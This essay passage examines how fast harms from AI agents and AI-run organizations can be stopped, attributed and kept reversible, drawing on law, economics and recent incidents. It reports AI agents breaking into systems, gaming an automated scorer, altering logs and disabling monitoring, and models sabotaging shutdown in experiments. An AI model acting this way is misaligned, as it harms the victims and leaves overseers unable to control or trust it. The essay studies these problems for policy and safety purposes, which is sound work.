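However, the harm from a fast decision can take time to become irreversible. The insurer can reinstate the policies as fast as it cancelled them. If one household in 20 makes a claim each year, about 14 of the 100,000 households will have a loss on any given day. If the insurer reinstated the policies the next morning, very few people would have needed cover while uninsured, and it could still honour their claims. If reinstatement took two years, there would be about 10,000 claims, and some of those families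 would already have sold houses they could not afford to repair.

Speed is more dangerous when each action binds someone else, as a trade on a stock exchange does. On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital began using new order-routing software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. Obsolete code on that server kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm.

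Knight lost more than $460 million. Its staff had every reason to hurry and could reach the servers directly, but they did not understand the problem and at one point made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Before trading began, an internal system had sent employees 97 emails mentioning an error, and nobody acted on them. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, so most of the traders on the other side kept their gains. Investors rescued the firm within days in exchange for most of its shares. Fourteen months after the loss, the commission fined the firm $12 million.

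People ran Knight, and its software was an ordinary program that pursued no goal. The case is still a useful historical example because everyone at the firm soon knew the orders were Knight's, but the 45 minutes it took to stop them was too long to prevent serious harm.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

Courts and regulators usually take much longer to act than AI-run organizations do, and AI agents may add to the delay. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which the user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. For example, a user might tell an agent to fill a hotel's empty rooms, and the agent might decide to do so by posting false reviews of the hotel next door.

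The neighbour would then have to work out whom to blame. The model's developer knows about its general weaknesses but not about the hotel. Another company may have adapted the model for hotels, and the hotel knows what it wanted but may know little about the model. Reed and colleagues argue that no single company has all of this information, and that supervising firms retrospectively becomes an ineffective way to manage the risks. Microsoft funded the research, though the suggestion that developers should share responsibility with users would not obviously help Microsoft.

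Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a "legal attribution gap" in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had permission to connect to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a public registry that ties each agent to a person or company, so they have some interest in making the gap look large. A 2024 Canadian case they cite, in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, suggests the gap is sometimes small. When a victim knows whose agent it was, courts can use familiar rules to hold the company responsible. Assigning responsibility is harder if the agent comes from an unknown source, or if several firms' agents together do something that none of the firms planned, such as fixing prices.

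In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki considered companies with no human controller. He built on Shawn Bayern's method for creating one under American law. Someone sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a piece of software decides, and then withdraws. The company can still own property, make contracts and go to court. Lawyers disagree about whether a court would accept a company with no members, but LoPucki thought software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries.

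He gave several reasons why governments would struggle to deal with such companies:

- They often do not know who controls the companies they register. The United States passed a law in 2021 to require companies to report this, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025.
- A company can file papers to become a company of another state or country, and keep its property and contracts.
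- Governments compete for registration fees, so one that banned these companies might simply lose them to another.

LoPucki expected AI-run companies to do best in crime, because courts cannot imprison software. These companies could also pay out their money as fast as they earned it, which would leave them, like the ferry company, with too few assets to pay a judgment.

But a company that can change its legal home in an afternoon still has customers, a bank and computers somewhere. A court could order the bank to freeze its account, or a cloud provider to cut off its service, without finding a human director. This is a strong answer to LoPucki as long as the software depends on businesses that courts can reach. It may not always depend on them. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access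 to a data centre.

### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

Two incidents in 2026 show how long the stages of a correction can take when AI agents cause the harm. The incidents are evidence about speed and attribution, not about AI-run organizations, because OpenAI was using the agents internally and people ran both OpenAI and the two organizations harmed. OpenAI is also well known and wealthy, which makes it much easier to hold responsible than one of LoPucki's companies.

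The first victim was an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health scheme. The second was Hugging Face.

| | Medicare statistics portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | June 19 (June 18 in the US) | July 8–13, mostly from July 11 |
| Victim finds out | September 11, from OpenAI's email | By July 16, through its own monitoring |
| OpenAI identifies its agents as the cause | By August 12 | July 20 |
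| OpenAI tells the victim | September 10 | About July 21 |
| Detailed accounts appear | November 23 | July 29 and August 26 |

Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly but did not know who was behind it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still did not know which AI model the attacker had used.

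OpenAI did not at first know of any link between its own agents and the attack on Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. It later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

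The attack also shows what agents can do by working in parallel. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. After one agent found a way to obtain files, hundreds were using it within hours.

Explaining why the agents did this took longer than identifying them. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the evidence suggested that its models were looking for solutions to a test of their hacking skills. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. According to The Decoder, METR argues that a thorough investigation requires access to the models, staff and complete records, but that a narrower one could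 establish the basic facts sooner.

Much of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no evidence of tampering with its public models. It could not undo the agents' access to some of its internal data, but OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved.

In the Medicare case, the longest delays were at OpenAI, not in a court. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into non-public files on the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. By August 12, almost eight weeks later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI took another four weeks to send an email.

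Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the email went to a public inbox that officials checked once a day, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after it was sent. The agent apparently created only a small test file on the server. If it had quietly altered records instead, the agency might have needed a backup from June, and many organizations do not keep backups that long.

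On November 16, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

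California also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, though the state may count violations differently. No court has ruled on the case, and any order would come long after Hugging Face repaired its systems, so it could only affect what OpenAI does next.

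### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Two incidents involving the same company are a small sample. Perez, whose work on stopping machines includes the Davis station case, studied 1,213 incidents from a public database of harms involving AI. He counted an incident as stopped only if someone or something interrupted the system while the harm was still going on. By that definition, 972 incidents, or 80%, were not stopped.

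In the other 241 incidents, an institution usually stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76, agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. Built-in technical stops accounted for only 32.

Perez then asked what would have been needed to stop the system in the 972 incidents where it was not stopped. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but in 506 no one had the legal authority to make someone use a technical means that already existed, and in 126 the technical means did not exist. The pattern is very different for agents.

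| Type of system | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 5 | 30 |

The overall figures therefore do not show that new legal powers would be enough to stop an AI-run organization. The figures for agents are little evidence about such organizations either, because 23 of the 30 agents with no technical means of stopping them were vehicles or robots, and only six were software.

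The coding may also contain errors. Perez had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, classify each incident separately, and he settled disagreements using rules he had set in advance. In about 80% of incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60%. When Perez checked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, he changed the coding of five, although he had deliberately picked hard ones.

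The split between legal and technical gaps is even less certain, because Perez has no measure of how often the models agreed on it. He also decided to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Someone who thinks platforms cannot reliably screen such content would count many of those cases as technical gaps.

The database is also limited to reported harms, so it probably leaves out many incidents in which a quick stop prevented any damage. The true share of harmful systems that get stopped could be well above 20%. Perez used a version from May 2026, which predates both OpenAI intrusions.

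### Becoming dependent without a sudden event

An AI-run organization could also become hard to correct even if it doesn't act fast or break into anything. Suppose a city lets AI agents run its benefits office, which has 400 caseworkers. The agents do the job well. Each year a fifth of the remaining caseworkers leave, and the city does not replace them. The office has 320 caseworkers after one year, 131 after five, and 43 after ten.

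If the city then decides that the agents have been treating some claimants unfairly, it may want people to take over again. If each experienced caseworker can train one new colleague a year, the staff can double annually. The city could get back to 400 caseworkers in about four months if it reversed course after the first year, but it would need more than three years after the tenth. Claimants need their money in the meantime, so the agents would have to keep running the office. The decision became harder to reverse every year without becoming irreversible at any single point, much as Collingridge described with older technologies.

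People may also become worse at noticing that something is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents produce steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that relying on agents erodes the skills needed to step in. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for when it fails. They recommend ways to keep those skills, such as rotating staff, so they do not consider the loss inevitable. The evidence on AI agents themselves is still early.

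In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar argument to whole societies. Employers, governments and media companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or customers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. These changes could reinforce one another. For instance, companies that need few workers might lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that collects most of its taxes from such companies has less to fear from voters. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence without a coup or other sudden event.

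In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described an economic version in which companies automate their management one at a time because automated firms make decisions faster and win more business. These firms increasingly trade with each other, until they form a network that can supply its own materials, energy and machines. People find the network too complicated to judge and too useful to turn off, while it gradually uses up resources that people need but machines don't. Shutting down one harmful company achieves little, because another takes over its business. A court order normally applies to a particular company, so it would be a poor way to correct the whole network.

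Critch's story is a thought experiment, and Kulveit and colleagues make a theoretical argument that nobody can yet test. Both underestimate what owners and voters could do, at least in the early stages. People who own shares in automated companies would still want them to make products for humans, and voters could tax the companies and share out the proceeds. But these powers, like the Hungarian voters' power to remove Orbán, are most useful while the institutions that enforce them still depend on people.

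### Reasons to expect a slower pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think fears of this kind overlook how slowly organizations change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A better model may come out every few months, but a hospital has to test it, train staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electric motors.

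Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI. Businesses have a reason to keep people in charge because they would lose money if they failed to control their systems. This argument is more convincing when the business itself bears the harm, as Knight did, than when the harm falls on strangers.

If they are right, courts and legislatures will have years or decades to prepare for a world in which AI runs most important institutions. Their argument is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden change across the economy, but it is less reassuring about individual cases. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone else to adopt AI. Slow adoption also would not prevent the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although it would give people more time to notice it.

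Many harms still require slow physical or legal steps, which is another reason for optimism. An AI-run landlord could send 10,000 eviction notices in a minute, but in most places it needs a court hearing before anyone has to leave. The tenants can object at that hearing, so the slowness of the courts protects them from being evicted quickly. An AI agent building a factory also has to wait for planning permission and building materials.

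This protection disappears where the law lets an organization act before a court reviews its decision. Australia's "robodebt" scheme used automated calculations to claim money from people who had received welfare payments, and the agency could collect it without going to court. Deanna Amato lost her tax refund to a debt that the Federal Court set aside in November 2019, after the government had stopped using the method. Robodebt was much simpler than an AI agent, but an AI-run agency with the same powers would not need to wait for a hearing either.

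Machines also leave records, which can make a correction faster. Hugging Face used AI to analyse its log of the attack and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. The first commercial models it tried refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run itself. Hugging Face could see from the logs what the agents had done, but it could not tell whose they were. To learn that, it had to wait for OpenAI, which had its own records and was willing to admit responsibility.

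Agents may tamper with such records too. Forlini reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack worked on a large project to alter the logs of their actions. According to the Associated Press, California's attorney general noted that OpenAI had since discovered agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Logs can speed up attribution only if the agents cannot change them.

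Governments can also act quickly. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released one of its most capable models to the public, the US government ordered the company to stop foreigners using it and a related model. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, access returned in stages and was fully restored on July 1. The order worked because the government knew which company to call and that company controlled the computers. It also cut off many users the government had not meant to stop, which often happens when action is taken quickly.

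### How far organizations are run by AI today

As of late 2026, there is no well-documented case of a large company or public agency in which AI agents make and carry out most operating decisions. The best-known attempts have been very small. In Project Vend, a 2025 trial by Anthropic and the company Andon Labs, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves.

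The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and at one point told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. None of this did lasting harm, because the sums were tiny and people were watching.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran shops in several cities. They had better tools, a second agent acted as chief executive, and the weeks with losses mostly disappeared. Anthropic thought stricter procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting a price, had helped a great deal. But the agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. When the Wall Street Journal put one of the machines in its newsroom, reporters talked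 the agent into giving away its stock and buying a games console, leaving the business more than $1,000 in debt.

Models have improved considerably since these trials, so the mistakes are poor evidence of what agents can do now. The trials are better evidence that an AI-run business still depends on people. Humans owned the shops, held the bank accounts and carried the boxes, and any of them could have closed the business the same day. An AI-run company that hired its own couriers and rented its own premises would be harder to close, but its landlord and bank would still deal with a legal owner whom a court could probably find.

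Larger organizations may become AI-run without announcing it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve an agent's requests repeatedly stop paying close attention. A manager who has to approve 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Officially, she makes every decision, and the company would name her if a regulator asked who was in charge.

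## Keeping a harm reversible until someone can decide

A manager with 14 seconds to check each of an agent's actions would have much longer to check the most dangerous ones if those waited until the next morning. Courts and regulators often face the same shortage of time, and they sometimes order everyone to leave things as they are while they decide. The decision takes as long as before, but less harm becomes irreversible in the meantime.

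### What waiting is worth

Waiting usually means giving something up, and economists have worked out when it is worthwhile. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by the economist Claude Henry showed that people who ignore what they might learn later place too little value on avoiding the irreversible choice.

Suppose a town owns a wood. A developer will pay $18 million for it now, or $16 million in a year. Nobody knows how much the wood is worth to the town if it stays, but a survey will settle that within the year. It is equally likely to be worth $30 million, because it protects the water supply, or nothing. The town has three choices:

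- **Sell now:** it gets $18 million.
- **Promise now to preserve the wood for good:** it gets $30 million or nothing, which averages $15 million.
- **Wait for the survey:** it keeps the wood if that is worth $30 million and otherwise sells for $16 million, which averages $23 million.

An official who compares only the two immediate choices will sell. Waiting is worth more than either because the town can choose after it knows the answer. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines the option value as the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the better immediate choice, here $5 million. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, simply used the averages.

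A small chance of good news can justify waiting. The town should wait if there is more than about one chance in seven that the wood is worth $30 million, whereas a permanent promise to preserve it would be better than an immediate sale only if the chance were above 60%. Waiting would still be the best choice if delay were much more expensive than in the example, with the developer's offer falling to $7 million after a year.

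If the survey never happens, waiting costs the town $2 million and the town learns nothing. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. But sometimes people learn only by acting. Researchers have to give a new drug to some patients to find out how it affects them, so they learn more from a small trial than from a year of waiting.

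Few researchers have measured option value. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified protecting more forest, but mattered much less than correctly estimating the forests' ordinary benefits, such as those to other countries.

### Orders that hold until the trial

A judge considering an interim order also has to choose before the facts are established, but her mistake could harm either party. The leading attempt to turn that choice into a rule comes from a dispute over surgical staplers.

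In June 1985 Hospital Products, a small manufacturer in serious financial trouble, told dealers that American Hospital Supply no longer distributed its staplers, although the two companies' contract had just renewed automatically. The distributor sued. In July a judge ordered Hospital Products to honour the contract until the trial, and the company appealed.

Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, upheld the order for a divided appeals court. He reasoned that a judge with an incomplete record should choose whichever course has the lower expected cost of a mistake. She should grant the order if

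P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>,

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H<sub>p</sub> is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if she wrongly refuses, and H<sub>d</sub> is the irreparable harm to the defendant if she wrongly grants it.

Suppose the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning. Wrongly refusing the order would cost the plaintiff $10 million, and wrongly granting it would cost the defendant $5 million. The expected cost of refusing is 0.4 × $10 million = $4 million, and the expected cost of granting is 0.6 × $5 million = $3 million. The judge should grant the order, although the plaintiff will probably lose the case. With these harms, the judge should grant it whenever the plaintiff's chance of winning is above one in three.

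The formula counts only harm that the final judgment could not repair. If damages could later make up for $6 million of the plaintiff's loss, the cost of refusing would fall to 0.4 × $4 million = $1.6 million, and the judge should refuse. In the stapler case, damages would have been adequate if Hospital Products had been able to pay them. But the distributor held between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers, which dealers might now be reluctant to buy, and Hospital Products was nearly bankrupt and unlikely to cover the loss. An interim order can therefore protect people from a defendant who is unable to pay damages, when a larger award would not help.

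The defendant needs protection too, so American courts normally require the plaintiff to post a bond that can compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. American Hospital Supply posted $5 million. The bond reduces H<sub>d</sub>, but only up to its amount, and the defendant still has to prove its losses. Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months after the order. Posner doubted that the order had caused the bankruptcy, because the company never asked the trial judge to lift it, but he accepted that payment from a bond might arrive too late to save a failing business.

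Judge Luther Swygert dissented, objecting to reducing a complex area of law to a formula, though Posner had described the formula as a summary of what courts already considered, not a new legal standard. According to a note on H2O's *A. L. K. Corp. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc*, American courts disagree about whether strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another, so a plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning might get an order from one court that another would refuse.

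### Gains that the loser keeps

The legal scholar Douglas Lichtman argues in *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) that Posner's formula leaves out half of the problem. A wrong decision harms one side, but it may also give the other side a benefit that no later judgment takes away. Lichtman imagines a company that holds a patent on a chemical process and asks a court to stop a rival's research. If the judge wrongly refuses, the patent owner suffers, and the rival also gets further with research it had no right to do. The rival then has less reason to settle or to look for a process that does not infringe.

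He adds two terms to the formula. B<sub>d</sub> is the defendant's irreversible gain from a wrongful refusal, and B<sub>p</sub> is the plaintiff's irreversible gain from a wrongful order. The judge should grant the order if

P × (H<sub>p</sub> + B<sub>d</sub>) > (1 − P) × (H<sub>d</sub> + B<sub>p</sub>).

Suppose the 40% chance and the harms are the same, but a wrongful order would give the plaintiff $4 million from a year without competition, and a wrongful refusal would give the defendant $1 million. The expected cost of refusing is now 0.4 × $11 million = $4.4 million, and the expected cost of granting is 0.6 × $9 million = $5.4 million, so the judge should refuse.

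If each side would gain as much from a mistake in its favour as it would lose from a mistake against it, the sums in the two brackets are equal. The judge should then grant the order only if the plaintiff has a better than even chance of winning, however large the harms are. Lichtman wants judges to focus mainly on the merits anyway, because they are better at assessing those than at valuing harms.

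His point matters most in markets with lock-in, where a company may keep the customers it won during a trial long after it loses the case. It matters less where a court can take back the gain. A judge may be able to make a company hand over wrongful profits even if she cannot revive the competitor it drove out of business.

### Mergers, a forest and an execution

Competition law shows what can happen without a pause. In 1957 El Paso Natural Gas bought another pipeline company, Pacific Northwest. The US government sued that year, but El Paso did not give up the business until 1974. In 1976 Congress passed a law requiring companies planning a large merger to notify the authorities and wait, normally for 30 days, and longer if officials ask for more documents. The companies stay separate during the review, so officials can block the merger without having to break up a combined company. Waiting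 gives officials time to learn, but they can still judge wrongly, as when the FTC allowed Facebook to buy Instagram.

If companies have already merged, an authority can issue a hold-separate order, which requires the buyer to run the two businesses independently until there is a decision. In August 2021 the gene-sequencing company Illumina completed its purchase of Grail, the developer of a blood test for cancer, while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. The Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate and banned the merger in 2022. Illumina, which was also fighting the FTC, made Grail independent again in June 2024. Three months later the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had no power to review the merger. The order kept the merger reversible, but it also prevented Illumina from combining the businesses for more than two years, and nobody knows what they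 would have achieved together.

The same court had more success in the Białowieża forest, one of Europe's last large areas of primeval lowland forest. In 2016 Poland's government approved tripling logging in part of it, arguing that foresters had to control an outbreak of bark beetles. The Commission sued in July 2017, and within days the court's vice-president provisionally ordered Poland to stop. Poland kept logging, saying that some trees endangered the public. On November 20 the court again ordered a halt, except where public safety strictly required felling, and warned that Poland would have to pay at least €100,000 for each day it disobeyed. Poland then withdrew its heavy logging machines. In April 2018 the court ruled that the logging had broken EU law.

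A fine could not have replaced a centuries-old tree, but the threat of a fine helped keep trees standing until the court could decide. The threat came about four months too late for the trees that loggers felled after the first order.

Walter LaGrand and his brother Karl, both German citizens, killed a bank manager during an attempted robbery in Arizona in 1982. The authorities did not tell them that a treaty entitled them to help from the German consulate, and an Arizona court sentenced both to death. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany applied to the International Court of Justice on March 2, the day before Walter's scheduled execution. The next day, the International Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter alive until the court had decided the case. The US government argued that such orders were not binding, and the US Supreme Court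 declined to intervene, partly because Germany had applied so late. Arizona executed Walter that day.

In 2001 the International Court of Justice ruled that its interim orders are binding and that the United States had violated the one in Walter LaGrand's case. The ruling may protect other prisoners, but it came too late for LaGrand, whose life had depended on whether officials in Arizona would obey a court in The Hague within a few hours. An interim order delays a harm only if someone carries it out, and the court could not threaten a fine or send officers to enforce it.

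### Delays, caps and undo for AI agents

A pause is easier to build into an AI agent than to impose on a government. As Perez explains, the language model inside an agent cannot send an email or move money by itself. It produces a request, and ordinary software with access to the account carries it out. Whatever the model outputs, that software can hold the request, refuse it or require a person's approval first.

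The first step is to list what the agent can do to the outside world, such as sending emails, making payments, changing databases and publishing posts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats this inventory as the provider's most basic task under EU rules. The table lists five ways to keep such actions reversible, and where each one fails.

| Tool | How it works | Where it helps | Where it fails |
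|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before execution | The software holds an action for minutes or days | Payments, deletions, cancelled contracts | Emergencies, and actions nobody checks during the delay |
| Spending cap | The software blocks payments above a limit | Purchases and trades | Harms that cost nothing to cause, such as publishing a secret |
| Escrow | A third party holds the money until the buyer accepts the goods | Purchases that the buyer can inspect | Injuries to anyone outside the deal |
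| Backup and undo | The software keeps earlier versions | Files, records and settings | Anything that has left the system, including a message somebody has read |
| Confirmation | A person approves the action first | Rare actions that are easy to understand | Frequent requests, and harms made up of many innocent-looking steps |

**A delay** gives other people a chance to notice a mistake. The insurer whose agents cancelled 100,000 policies overnight could have emailed the customers at once but delayed the cancellations by two weeks. Customers would then have complained while they still had cover. But a two-week delay would be disastrous if the agent's job were to lock a hacker out of a hospital's computers.

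A spending cap limits the loss to roughly the cap multiplied by the time it takes to stop the agent. If an agent can spend $500 a day and nobody stops it for two days, the company loses at most $1,000. But a thousand agents with the same cap could lose $1 million over the same two days, so a company that runs many agents needs a limit on their total spending. Knight Capital lacked adequate controls of this kind. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that its software did not reliably block new orders when the firm's total exposure exceeded a set limit.

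Escrow suits an agent that orders 500 chairs from an unfamiliar supplier, because the buyer can inspect the chairs before the supplier gets the money. It doesn't help if the chairs later collapse and injure customers, because the supplier already has the money by then, and withholding it would not have undone the injuries.

Backups protect data only if the agent cannot reach them. Otherwise, an agent clearing disk space could delete the records and their copies in the same minute. Perez cites research showing that many agents in use still lack ways to reverse their actions or contain the damage.

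Confirmation works best if people save it for actions they cannot undo. If only 20 of the manager's 2,000 daily approvals concern irreversible actions and the rest go ahead automatically, she has 24 minutes for each of the 20. But someone has to sort the actions correctly, and a series of reversible steps can add up to an irreversible result. According to Perez, agents often go wrong by crossing a line gradually. In one study he cites, a simple monitor detected most violations three or four steps in advance, which might be early enough to pause the agent.

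None of these tools can make a leaked secret private again or undo an injury. A delay or a confirmation may prevent the act, if the person checking it recognizes the danger. It is often safer not to give an agent the ability to cause such harms. An agent that books appointments doesn't need to read patients' medical notes, and a warehouse robot that moves slowly enough gives people time to get out of the way.

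These precautions also make agents less useful. A company whose agents wait a day before every purchase may lose business to a competitor whose agents don't, and a company whose staff confirm every action saves little labour.

### A duty to be able to stop

Some laws go further and require a way to interrupt the whole system. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and the courts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and that many AI agents may not count as high-risk.

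A safe state can be hard to define for an agent. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new server and deleting the old copies as it goes. If someone stops it halfway, neither server has a complete set. The problem is worse in chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent. They have to shut the plant down in a fixed order.

Perez objects that the Act requires providers to build a stop button but doesn't settle who may order its use, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. Companies that use a high-risk system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but the same gaps remain. He examined forty AI laws, policies and company frameworks and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop a system, and none of those requirements were complete.

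He proposes two sets of measures. The first aims to make sure that somebody can stop a dangerous system:

- Companies would have to maintain a working means of stopping an agent at every point where that is possible, such as the model, the software around it and the cloud service.
- A public authority could order an emergency halt by those who run the infrastructure.
- Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop must rest.

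The second set is for times when a stop comes late, reaches only part of the system or meets resistance. It includes duplicate ways of stopping, fallbacks that do not depend on AI, and measures to contain and repair harm that has already begun. This set is more unusual than the first, and it seems essential for an agent that works through many accounts at once, since closing one may leave the others active.

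He thinks the controls have to be outside the agent because instructions are unreliable. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Putting that instruction in the system prompt made most of them more likely to resist. These tests were artificial, and Perez notes that resistance was much rarer, about 16%, in a study built on realistic situations. Agents can also stop too readily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative powers because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

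### Stopping Fable 5

The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 took effect within hours. It led the company to withdraw two models from everyone because the company could not tell which users were foreign. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. Willison (2026), a user, was checking every minute or so whether Fable 5, the public version of the model, still worked. It stopped working for him at 9:59 pm, about four hours and 40 minutes after the order arrived.

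The grounds for the order remain in dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government did not publish the order or a specific finding about national security, so outsiders cannot check whether the government had better evidence. Perez adds that the government never stated its legal basis either.

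Anthropic wanted this power to be subject to a legal process with transparent rules and technical evidence, and did not argue that governments should lack it. During the suspension it trained a new filter that, by the company's account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. The government first let selected US organizations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, then lifted the remaining controls on June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

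The stop was in one sense fully reversible, because Anthropic could turn the models back on, but its customers lost 18 days of access. Some were presumably using the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, and an attacker could have exploited one of those flaws in the meantime. If the government was right about the danger, that risk may have been worth accepting, but outsiders can't judge this from what the government has published.

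### The harm done by stopping

The most serious objection to all these tools is that using them means treating the existing situation as safe. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as it does when governments delay cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and sometimes no option keeps every possibility open.

Suppose a new drug would save 50 lives a week. Regulators think there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden defect that would kill 20,000 people before anyone noticed. Another six months of tests would reveal any such defect. Waiting would avoid 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 deaths on average, but 50 × 26 = 1,300 people would die without the drug in the meantime, so the cautious choice is to approve it now. If the chance of a defect were 10%, waiting would avoid 2,000 deaths on average and would be right. Regulators may still wait too often, because the public can identify people who died from a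 bad drug more easily than people who died while a good one was under review.

The formulas for option value and interim orders can take account of this because both include the losses caused by waiting, so they do not always favor delay. But someone has to supply the numbers, and a person who wants to stop something can supply alarming ones. If the possible harm is 100 times the loss a suspension would cause, Posner's formula justifies the suspension whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 101. An official who is allowed to keep the evidence secret could use this reasoning to stop almost anything.

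Governments have a clear motive to seek temporary orders when they want to stop criticism. In June 1971 the Nixon administration got court orders that stopped the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The newspaper won in the Supreme Court after 15 days. If an election had fallen within those 15 days, people would have voted without the story, and the later victory would not have changed that. A government that could freeze a rival party's bank accounts, or switch off the AI systems its opponents relied on, could do similar damage with an order that a court later cancelled.

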